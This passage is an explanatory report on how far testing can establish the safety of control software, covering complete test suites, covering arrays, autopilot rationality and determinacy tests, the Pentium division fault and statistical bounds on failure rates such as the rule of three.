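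This growth matters because small additions to software can greatly increase its number of states. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number. They find it somewhat surprising that researchers have taken so much interest in *m*-complete suites, since a tester who can't see inside a system has no sensible way to limit *m* to a small number. If a programmer adds a ten-bit trip counter to the interlock, the interlock can have 2,048 states instead of two, and the number of tests in the W-method's suite has more than 600 digits.

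No method can avoid the exponential growth if it assumes only a limit on the number of states. Edward Moore, who first studied such experiments, gave the example of a combination lock. A lock with a six-digit code needs only about seven states, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try a million combinations. A fault in a controller can be just as hard to find if it appears only after one particular sequence of inputs.

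Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every extra state lies within *k* inputs of a state that the state cover reaches. They prove that the W-method's suites are complete under this assumption too, and that the machines it allows can be much larger. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, *k* = 2 allows machines of up to 9,309 states instead of 57. The six tests for the interlock likewise catch any faulty version with up to five states, if each state is at most one input away from those reached by no input or by "door". Vaandrager and Melse's assumption seems more natural for programming errors, since many show up soon after an ordinary operation. It is still false for an interlock that fails after the hundredth time the doors open.

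### Requirements, input classes and a train controller

Jan Peleska, Wen-ling Huang and their colleagues have tried to make complete suites small enough for industrial use. One way is to test only the behaviour that matters for safety. In Huang and Peleska's method, the tester lists the critical pairs of state and input and specifies which outputs are acceptable for each. For example, a train that is going too fast should apply its service brakes. Applying the much harder emergency brakes instead is uncomfortable but acceptable, whereas releasing the brakes is not.

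They applied the method to a slightly simplified version of a real controller for aircraft cabin signs, with 24 states and nine inputs. One requirement was that whenever the cabin loses pressure, the fasten-seat-belt signs go on and the return-to-seat signs in the lavatories go off, so that nobody in a lavatory is encouraged to leave it.

| Extra states allowed for | Tests for the whole specification | Tests for the pressure requirement |
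|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 193 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 1,737 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 15,633 |

Testing only the pressure requirement takes less than half as many tests, but each extra state still multiplies the number of tests by about nine, the number of inputs. Every controller in the assumed class that violates the requirement fails at least one of these tests. A controller may also fail because of a deviation unrelated to the requirement. Huang and Peleska devised suites that also avoid such false alarms, but these suites are usually larger, with 16 tests instead of 4 in one small example.

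The other way to reduce the number of tests is to group the inputs. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes this for an autonomous freight train. The train's controller receives continuous quantities such as position and speed, so it has infinitely many possible inputs, but it can only brake, coast or accelerate. It chooses between these by checking conditions such as whether the speed is above 22 metres per second, and these conditions divide all possible inputs into 28 classes. The model of the controller has six states. A method that needs fewer tests than the W-method then gives about 600 tests, none longer than four steps.

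A single input can stand for its whole class if the program uses the same conditions as the model. In the model, the train brakes above 22 metres per second. If the program uses the same limit, a passed test at 30 shows that the train also brakes at 23. But the test would also pass if the program used a limit of 27, and then the train would not brake at 25.

Eder and colleagues explain how developers can check these assumptions. The developers of a safety-critical controller have its source code, so they can use static analysis (checking the code without running it) to confirm both the conditions and the number of states. If a tool generates the code directly from the model, Eder and colleagues regard the number of states as guaranteed. This answers the objection that nobody can limit *m*, at least for small modules whose code is available. It also makes the method partly a proof about the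 code. The tests then show that the program takes the right action for each combination of state and input class.

The results apply to the logic of a software module. The researchers do not propose complete suites for the whole train, where the module works with real sensors and brakes, and they note that aviation guidance on formal methods always requires some tests on the target hardware. Many module tests make no sense as journeys, such as one in which the train is suddenly close to its destination and then far away again. The researchers also exclude neural network controllers from the proposal, because conventional methods cannot specify and verify their behaviour.

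### Continuous systems and the grid argument

Grouping inputs works when a few explicit conditions determine how a program handles them. For a physical quantity, such as the distance at which a vehicle stops, engineers can instead assume that small changes in the situation change the quantity only slightly.

Suppose the shuttle brakes for an obstacle, and its *safety margin* is the distance in metres left when it stops. A margin of zero or more counts as safe. The margin depends on the load and the slope of the road, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the possible situations fill a square. Suppose also that the margin changes by at most *L* metres per unit of distance in this square. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant.

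The tester divides the square into equal cells and runs one test at the centre of each. Every point in a cell is within *r* of its centre, where *r* is half the cell's diagonal. So if the margin at the centre is at least *L* × *r*, it can't fall below zero anywhere in the cell. If this holds for every cell, the whole domain is safe.

With *D* parameters and *c* cells along each side, each cell has a half-diagonal of √*D*/(2*c*). Take *L* = 2, and suppose every test shows a margin of at least 0.5 metres. The argument then holds when 2 × √*D*/(2*c*) is at most 0.5, so *c* must be at least 2√*D*. For load and slope this gives *c* ≥ 2.83, so three cells along each side are enough, and nine tests cover every combination of load and slope.

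| Parameters | Cells along each side | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 7 | 282,475,249 |

With ten parameters, a simulator that runs a thousand tests a second would need a little over three days, which is feasible. On a test track, at five minutes a test, the same tests would take about 2,700 years. A better arrangement than a grid of cubes might need far fewer tests. But a test that shows a margin of 0.5 covers only the points within a distance of 0.25, and it takes at least 411,000 ten-dimensional balls of that radius to cover the cube.

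The number of tests needed depends heavily on the ratio of *L* to the measured margin. If the shuttle had a full metre to spare in every test, four cells along each side would be enough for ten parameters, and the number of tests would fall from 282 million to about one million. A design with a large margin needs far fewer tests than one that only just meets its limit. But if *L* were 200 instead of 2, even two parameters would need 80,089 tests.

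Engineers can sometimes calculate *L* from physics. The stopping-distance formula shows that driving one metre per second faster adds at most about 3.2 metres at speeds up to 50 km/h. This value is only as accurate as the model of the brakes. For other quantities there may be no usable *L*. When the shuttle merges, it waits if a car is 5.9 seconds away and pulls out if the car is 6.1 seconds away, so a tiny change in the car's position can reverse the shuttle's decision and make the margin jump. A tester can handle such a jump by testing the two sides separately, but has to know where it is. The argument also fails if the margin depends on something that isn't among the parameters, such as the temperature of the brakes.

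Many driving functions have far more than ten parameters, so testers look for stronger assumptions. They may assume that a controller that passes a harder test also passes every easier one of the same kind, or that each failure depends on only a few parameters.

### What can justify the assumption?

The tests that rely on an assumption can't also be the evidence for it. The program with the extra cubic term and the interlock with the hidden state both passed every test, and a shuttle whose margin drops below zero in a narrow band between the cell centres would pass the grid tests too. Tests can sometimes refute an assumption. If two tests 0.1 apart have margins that differ by 0.4 metres, *L* is at least 4. But if no tested pair differs that much, *L* may still be larger than assumed.

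The justification therefore has to come from elsewhere. In slides for a testing course, Gaudel (2017) considers some basic assumptions reasonable, such as that a system is deterministic and handles bounded integers correctly. Others need to be checked separately, for example through static analysis of the program, preliminary tests or knowledge of the environment. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* adds that writing hypotheses down shows which further proofs, tests or measurements would be useful. For the ticket counter, a reviewer who reads "regularity above three tickets" would ask how many bits the count has.

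Designers can also make an assumption true. If they build the interlock as a circuit with only one bit of memory, it can have only two states as long as the hardware works properly. Three tests then prove its logic correct. A safety case for it would need the test results, the circuit diagram and evidence that the factory built the circuit as drawn.

The town may have no grounds for assuming any limit on the number of states, for example if the supplier delivers the interlock as a sealed unit and refuses to disclose the code. In the extreme case, where the system could be "any demonic system", there is no sensible way of testing it, according to Gaudel's slides. Even a million passed tests on the sealed unit would not prove that it never lets the shuttle drive off with its doors open. The town might reasonably conclude that such failures are rare, but that is a statistical claim, and it depends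 on how well the tests represent the stops the shuttle will make.

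## Do real control systems satisfy the assumptions that make a few tests enough?

Testers of automated vehicles often assume that a vehicle that can handle a hard situation can also handle every easier one of the same kind. Software testers often assume that each failure depends on only a few parameters, so they can test the parameters a few at a time. Both assumptions are test hypotheses, and either can be false. Researchers have checked the first against the behaviour of real driving systems and the second against records of software failures.

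### The hardest case a vehicle can still handle

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines one situation as at least as hard as another if every control policy that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. A control policy, in the paper's terms, is the sequence of positions and speeds that a vehicle follows in response to a situation. For example, if the shuttle can safely pull out in front of a car 80 metres away, it can safely do the same when the car is 120 metres away, so the second situation is easier. Some situations can't be ranked against each other, such as one with a closer car and more room ahead of the shuttle and one with a more distant car and less room.

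Li and colleagues describe a merge with four parameters:

- the distance from the vehicle under test to the merge point;
- the speed of the vehicle under test;
- the distance from the merge point to the arriving car, which has right of way;
- the distance from the merge point to the vehicle in front, on the road the vehicle is joining.

The tests don't need to vary the speeds of the other two vehicles, because for given distances the merge is hardest when the arriving car drives at the speed limit and the vehicle in front stands still. The vehicle under test can then either wait before the merge point or go, and engineers can calculate when going is safe from how hard it can accelerate and brake.

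Suppose the shuttle stands 8 metres before the merge point and accelerates by 1 metre per second every second. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and both vehicles have the brakes described earlier, which act after 0.4 seconds and then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. The following calculation omits the lengths of the vehicles.

1. The shuttle reaches the merge point after 4 seconds, at 4 metres per second.
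2. In those 4 seconds the arriving car covers 55.6 metres.
3. The car may then have to stop behind the shuttle, which takes another 24.9 metres. It must therefore start at least 80.4 metres away.
4. The shuttle needs 3.2 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so the vehicle in front must be at least 3.2 metres beyond the merge point.

The hardest merge from this position has the car 80.4 metres away and the vehicle in front 3.2 metres beyond the merge point. If either distance is shorter, the only safe policy is to wait.

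A test beyond this limit would fail the shuttle for a crash it could not avoid by going. Many automatic test generators produce such unfair tests. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 accidents from one such generator, in which other vehicles were at fault in 151. Tests can also be too easy. If two vehicles approach a merge point at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of it, they will miss each other whenever one is more than 10 metres closer to it than the other, even if neither driver is looking.

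If the shuttle passes the hardest merge by pulling out, the same manoeuvre would also be safe with a larger gap and more room ahead. Li and colleagues call a controller *rational* if passing a harder test implies passing every easier one of the same kind. For a rational shuttle, this one test covers about 76,000 combinations of the two distances, counting whole metres up to 320. Nobody knows a vehicle's acceleration and braking exactly, so in practice the tester runs several tests around the calculated values.

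The definition of "harder" guarantees that a safe policy exists in the easier case, but not that the controller will choose it. The definition is also based on where the other vehicles are, not on how well the sensors can detect them. A car 120 metres away leaves the shuttle more time than one 80 metres away, but it appears smaller in a camera image. A shuttle that doesn't detect the more distant car fails the easier test, even if it always makes sensible decisions based on what it detects.

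### How eight autopilots behaved

Li and colleagues report simulator tests of eight openly available autopilots. Four are modular, with separate programs for tasks such as planning and control: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots supplied with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end AI systems, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. The researchers tested merging, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights. They found four main kinds of failure:

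- *Boundary failures.* As the gap grows, an autopilot has to switch from waiting to going. Near this point it sometimes goes too early.
- *Easier-case failures.* The autopilot passes a test and then crashes or breaks a rule in an easier one.
- *Needless waiting.* The autopilot goes in one case but waits in an easier one. Only Apollo did this, in 12.7 per cent of merges.
- *General failures.* The autopilot fails whatever the distances. Autoware, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive never completed a lane change, however much room they had.

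The table gives the first two kinds as a share of the test cases, for the autopilots in which they occurred.

| Scenario | Boundary failures | Easier-case failures |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.8% (Apollo) to 31.5% (LGSVL) | InterFuser 1.7%, Transfuser 4.2%, LMDrive 4.9% |
| Lane change | 10.5% (LGSVL) to 29.4% (Apollo) | InterFuser 3.8%, Apollo 3.9% |
| Intersection with yield signs | 47.5% (Carla) to 71.5% (Transfuser) | None |
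| Intersection with traffic lights | 6.7% (InterFuser) to 27.9% (Apollo) | MILE 7.3% |

All four AI autopilots and one of the four modular ones therefore failed easier cases after passing harder ones. The percentages are small, but the argument from the hardest case holds only if they are zero. Boundary failures weaken the argument less because they occur near the calculated limit, where the tester is already looking, while easier-case failures can occur anywhere.

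*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed results for the AI autopilots. The researchers ran each test five times because the simulator could produce different sensor data for the same situation. In one test, the autopilot InterFuser merged safely in all five runs with the arriving car 15 metres away and the vehicle in front 200 metres beyond the merge point. When the vehicle in front was at 240 metres, an easier case, one of the five runs ended in a crash. The arriving car, which InterFuser was also driving, failed to stop behind the car that had just merged.

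Some of these failures may be due to chance. A vehicle that crashes in one run out of five still has about a one-in-three chance of passing five runs in a row, so a few more runs of the harder case might have ended in a crash too. That would not make the tests more reliable, because a pass would then not even guarantee another pass in the same situation.

Chance also makes it harder to compare the two kinds of autopilot. The researchers had tested the modular ones earlier, in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024). For those tests they fixed the random settings so that every run was repeatable, and the simulator gave the autopilots the other vehicles' positions. The AI autopilots had to work out these positions from simulated sensor data. The modular autopilots might have behaved less consistently if they had faced the same difficulty.

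Other drivers' reactions can also change the order of difficulty. When Apollo approached a merge at 15 metres per second, it usually went ahead if the arriving car was 65 to 80 metres away, waited if it was 90 to 150 metres away, and went ahead if it was 160 metres or more away. Apollo was also driving the arriving car, which stopped and let the first car in when it was close, but moved over within its lane and drove past when it was farther away. The calculation of the hardest case assumes that the arriving car keeps to the speed limit and doesn't react.

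A vehicle can also pass a hard test for the wrong reason. In the traffic-light tests, the light changes to yellow just as the test begins, and the vehicle has to decide whether it can still cross in time. InterFuser and MILE nearly always crossed safely, but when the researchers looked more closely, they found that both also drove through lights that were already red. The two systems may have done well on the hard decision because they ignored the lights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests of critical situations can miss faults in simple ones.

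### Rotated maps and irrelevant cars

Testers can look for irrational behaviour without knowing which case is hardest, by checking whether the vehicle does equally well in two situations that allow exactly the same safe policies. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the whole arrangement of vehicles is rotated on the map, even though distances and speeds stay the same.

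They also added cars that should have made no difference. LMDrive merged in front of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When a second car followed at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although it could have merged ahead of both as before. Waiting was safe, but LMDrive's decision depended on something outside the four parameters. A tester who varies only those four would not discover this.

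Hard tests are still good at finding faults. On the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark of mostly longer drives in simulated traffic, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no accidents while merging. In the tests near the calculated limits, all four AI autopilots had merging accidents. A failed hard test is therefore informative whether or not the controller is rational. Testers need to assume rationality only when they use a pass to draw conclusions about easier cases.

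These results show that developers can't assume rationality, but not how a commercial robotaxi behaves. The researchers tested open systems in simulators, in four types of scenario and from only a few starting positions and speeds. The AI autopilots had top speeds of 14 to 23 km/h, and the researchers note that low speeds can hide faults.

### Determinacy

Rationality reduces the number of gaps to test, but the vehicle can still approach the merge from many distances. One test would also cover every position the vehicle passes through on the way if the autopilot were what Li and colleagues call *determinate*. A determinate autopilot, when started from any of those intermediate states, continues the manoeuvre as it did in the original test. A deterministic autopilot, which always behaves the same way in the same situation, need not be determinate.

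In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, Apollo needed 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Once it had slowed to 15 metres per second, it needed another 20.4 metres. But when it began braking at 15 metres per second, it needed 31.7 metres. At that speed, with an obstacle 25 metres away, Apollo would stop in time if it had been braking from 20 metres per second, but would hit the obstacle if it had only just begun to brake.

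The Carla autopilot showed the same problem when accelerating. In one test, it started 11.05 metres from an intersection at 5 metres per second and crossed safely in front of a car 27.6 metres away. When it had travelled 2.7 metres, its speed was 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test with those positions and that speed, the autopilot accelerated more slowly and hit the other car. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was determinate when braking.

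This isn't always a fault in the vehicle. Apollo builds up its braking force gradually, so a car that is already braking stops sooner than one that has just begun. The town's shuttle isn't determinate either. From 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop if it is already braking hard, but if it hasn't begun to brake, the 0.4-second delay adds another 4 metres. The description of the starting state omits what the brakes are doing, much as the tests of the door interlock omitted its hidden third state. Adding the state of the brakes as a parameter removes the discrepancy but gives the tester more cases to test.

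If a vehicle is rational and determinate, Li and colleagues can reduce the four parameters almost to one. Rationality means that only the smallest safe distances to the other vehicles need testing, and determinacy means that only the longest approach needs testing. They then divide the remaining parameter, the vehicle's starting speed, into intervals. From 8 metres away, the shuttle needs a gap of at least 80.4 metres if it starts from rest, but only 52.6 metres if it starts at 3 metres per second. The room it needs ahead rises from 3.2 to 4.5 metres. If it passes the tests at both speeds, the method covers every speed in between, as long as the gap is at least 80.4 metres and the room ahead is at least 4.5 metres. These limits exclude some safe merges, such as one at 2 metres per second with a gap of 70 metres, but more tests at intermediate speeds would cover most of them.

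Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently provide strong enough guarantees for autopilots, and that developers should design them to be rational and determinate. They suggest calculating each step of a manoeuvre only from the current state, which makes braking and acceleration determinate. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end AI system.

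The results show only that, in five of these eight autopilots, a pass in a hard case did not guarantee a pass in easier ones. A claim that doesn't depend on this inference, such as a statistical limit on the failure rate, needs a separate assessment. Developers can make part of a system rational. For the shuttle's six-second rule, a reviewer can confirm from the code that a larger gap never changes "go" to "wait". The sensors would still need tests at both long and short range.

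### Do failures depend on only a few parameters?

Two parameters, the type of vehicle and its speed, are enough to trigger the motorcycle fault described earlier, so a tester who tries every pair of values will find it.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) used failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database to count how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. Depending on the system, 70 to 97 per cent of the failures needed no more than two conditions, and 89 to 99 per cent no more than three. None needed more than six. Later research supports this pattern, with "all, or nearly all" failures involving at most six factors, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops tools for testing such combinations.

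These figures describe failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. Failures that need ten conditions at once are rarer and harder to diagnose, so reports probably underrepresent them. The figures are good evidence about most failures but weak evidence that no failure needs more than six conditions.

A *covering array* is a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. With three yes-or-no parameters there are eight configurations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

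| Test | Wet road | Low sun | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

In any two columns, all four combinations of yes and no appear.

The saving is much larger for the merge with ten parameters and ten values each, which has 10¹⁰ configurations. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and each test contains only one of them, so covering all triples takes at least 1,000 tests. A simple construction needs 1,331:

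1. Number the parameters from 0 to 9, and number the values of each parameter from 0 to 9 as well.
2. Choose three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* from 0 to 10. In the corresponding test, parameter *i* gets the remainder of *a* + *bi* + *ci*² after division by 11. There are 11³ = 1,331 choices, so there are 1,331 tests.
3. If the remainder is 10, use any permitted value instead.

For any three parameters and any three values, exactly one choice of *a*, *b* and *c* produces those values, because three values determine a polynomial of degree 2, as they did for the stopping-distance program. (This also holds for remainders because 11 is prime.) At five minutes each on a test track, these tests would take less than five days of continuous testing, compared with about 95,000 years for all configurations. Covering every combination of six parameters by the same method requires 11⁶ tests, or about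 1.8 million, which would take 17 years on the track but half an hour in a simulator that runs a thousand merges a second.

Suppose each failure is triggered by a combination of three or fewer parameter values, whatever the values of the other parameters. If the shuttle passes all 1,331 tests, none of the 10¹⁰ configurations fails, because any combination that triggers a failure would have appeared in at least one test. This conclusion covers only the listed parameters and values, not the values in between.

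Testing every combination of three parameters may not be enough for driving. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A covering array for triples might have missed this combination, so NIST recommends testing combinations of five to seven factors. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues. In that study, tests of all triples found every type of fault the researchers had listed for their automated driving systems, while random tests and automated searches for failures sometimes missed some.

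### Neural networks and neuron coverage

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied conventional software, which usually makes a decision by checking a few conditions. A neural network combines thousands of inputs. Researchers have often made image classifiers fail by changing many pixels slightly, where no small group of pixels caused the error. The limit of six therefore doesn't hold when the parameters are pixels.

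It might still hold for broader parameters such as weather, lighting and type of vehicle, but there seems to be no comparable body of failure data for learned components. Also, "a white truck against a bright sky" describes countless different images, and a network may recognise the truck in one and miss it in another. Passing a test therefore doesn't show that the network handles even the tested combination, unless the tester also assumes that the network treats all such images alike.

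Code coverage doesn't help much either, because most networks execute nearly the same code for every image. Researchers therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. But a test set can achieve high neuron coverage without testing much. Two tests, at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, give full coverage of the two-unit network discussed earlier, which computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). These tests would not detect a fault that affects only values near 0.5.

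Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular outputs. NIST also considers it far from clear that neuron coverage has much to do with safety. A safety case should therefore not treat high neuron coverage as evidence that a network is correct on untested images.

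### The Pentium division fault

Conventional systems can also pass a test on one input and fail on a nearby one. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,728 correctly, but when the divisor was 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The processor worked out each quotient using a lookup table. Five of the table's 1,066 entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. A division could reach one of these entries only if ten binary digits of the divisor formed one of five particular patterns, and even then most divisions came out right. If each binary digit counts as a parameter, the failure occurs only when at least ten parameters have particular values at once, so tests covering every combination of values for any six parameters could have missed it.

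Random testing would probably have missed the fault too. About one in nine billion random pairs of numbers gave a wrong answer, so a billion random divisions had only about a one-in-ten chance of including one. An engineer who knew the design could have found the fault by checking the 1,066 table entries against the formula that defines them. Dijkstra recommended this kind of reasoning from a mechanism's structure.

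Intel at first argued that the fault hardly mattered because a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated that it would happen once every 24 days. The estimates differed because the companies made different assumptions about how many divisions people perform and with which numbers.

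## How low a failure rate can tests without a failure demonstrate?

The town can't inspect the code of its sealed door interlock, but it can run many tests and conclude that failures are rare. Engineers often express how rare failures are as a *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that the system fails in a randomly chosen situation that requires it to act. Each stop is a demand on the interlock, which fails if it lets the shuttle drive off with its doors open.

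### The rule of three

Suppose the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is *p*, and the tester draws each test independently and at random from the situations the system will meet in use.

1. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this probability is 0.999^*n*. If *p* is larger, the probability is smaller.
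4. The first *n* for which 0.999^*n* falls below 0.05 is 2,995.

So a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. If the interlock passes them all, statisticians say that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. To support a pfd below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, it would have to pass 29,956 tests in a row.

In general, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* tests without a failure support a bound of about 3/*n* on *p*, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same two multipliers for software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

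| Bound on the pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible situations. The result is the same whether the merge has 10¹⁰ configurations or infinitely many, because the tester is estimating how often failures occur in use and doesn't need to test every configuration. A tiny sample can therefore support a safety claim without any knowledge of the code. But the claim is weaker than those in the last two sections, since a system with a known fault can satisfy it.

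Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests without a failure. To show that the shuttle has fewer than one collision in 100,000 merges, the town would need 299,572 merges without a collision. At 200 merges a day, that would take one shuttle a little over four years. A simulator that runs a thousand merges a second would take about five minutes, but its merges count only if they resemble real ones closely enough.

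### What "95 per cent confidence" means

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the pfd were 1 in 1,000 or worse, fewer than 5 in 100 such series of tests would end without a failure. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that this particular system has a pfd below 1 in 1,000. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) stress in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that these are very different statements, although decision makers call both "confidence".

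Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 interlock designs, of which 990 have a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 and ten are perfect. About 49 of the 990 pass all 2,995 tests by luck, and the ten perfect ones pass too. So about five in six of the designs that pass don't meet the requirement, although the buyer can claim 95 per cent confidence for each of them. To work out the probability that a passing design meets the requirement, the buyer has to know or assume something about the designs before testing.

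The test can also reject good systems. An interlock with a pfd of 1 in 2,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, its pfd would have to be about 1 in 58,000. A developer who wants to demonstrate a bound this way therefore needs a system far better than the bound.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability that people usually want. The observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revises these beliefs after seeing the test results. They consider a system that runs continuously and fails at random at a constant rate of *λ* failures per hour, so the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λt*).

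1. Before the test, the observer considers every value of *λ* equally plausible. This is their way of representing prior ignorance.
2. The system runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For a given *λ* this had probability *e*^(−*λt*₀), so the observer's belief in that value shrinks by this factor. Rescaled so that the total probability is 1, the belief has the density *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀).
3. The chance of a further *t* hours without failure is the average of *e*^(−*λt*) over this density, which is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

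If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. It has a 99 per cent chance of running another 10 hours, but only a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. An observer can give a system an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure only after seeing it run that long without one.

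Under the same assumption, the probability that *λ* is below 3/*t*₀ is 95 per cent, so the Bayesian calculation gives the same number as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption is rather unrealistic, because engineers nearly always know something about a system before they test it. They therefore also calculate how confident an observer would have to be before the test. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the system meets the requirement must have believed, before the test, that it had a 46 per cent chance of surviving that long. The test raised this to 50 per cent, so the observer has to justify nearly all of that confidence with other evidence.

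### What one failure does to the numbers

If the interlock fails once in 2,995 tests, the 95 per cent bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Demonstrating 1 in 1,000 with one failure allowed takes 4,742 tests instead of 2,995, because the probability of no failures plus the probability of exactly one, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), must still be below 0.05.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance, because running 2,995 tests and continuing to 4,742 only if there has been exactly one failure gives a bad system two chances to pass. An interlock with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation, one failure during the first *t*₀ hours reduces the chance of a further *t*₀ hours without failure from a half to a quarter.

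These numbers apply if the developer leaves the system unchanged. Usually the developer repairs the fault, and the earlier results are then for a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

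Statisticians have tried to avoid starting again by using *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the times between successive failures as developers find and repair faults. Further testing and repair tend to improve reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next one. At the 130th failure, the ratio was about 70. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

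### One failure in a billion flights

Littlewood and Strigini show why designers ask for a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour in a critical aircraft system. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing several copies in parallel shortens the test in proportion to the number of copies.

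| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times are for a system that only just meets the requirement. To demonstrate the requirement at 95 per cent confidence, the copies would have to run without a failure for three times as long, about 3.4 million years for one copy and 340 years for 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

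They also checked whether reliability growth models could shorten the test. For six experimental programs, they assumed that each repair reduces the failure rate by a constant factor, and calculated how long testers would need to find the last fault that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail independently, two fail at the same time only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But someone has to show that they fail independently. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much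 more often than independence would predict, perhaps because programmers find the same inputs difficult.

### Systems that rarely have to act

People remember Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years, but their paper also has a less often cited table in which some systems reach this level of reliability in a feasible time.

Suppose a system has to respond to *K* inputs an hour, and its probability of failure in *t* hours must be at most *P*. It receives *Kt* inputs in that time, so it may fail on at most a fraction *P*/(*Kt*) of them. A system at this limit fails on average once in *Kt*/*P* tests. If each test takes time *R*, the expected time to a failure is *RKt*/*P*. A system that rarely has to act can fail on a larger share of its inputs and still meet the requirement, so it needs fewer tests.

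Butler and Finelli worked this out for a probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, with a tenth of a second per test:

| How often the system has to act | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A demonstration at 95 per cent confidence again takes three times as long, or about 48 days for a system that acts once a month. Testing saves time by skipping the wait between demands.

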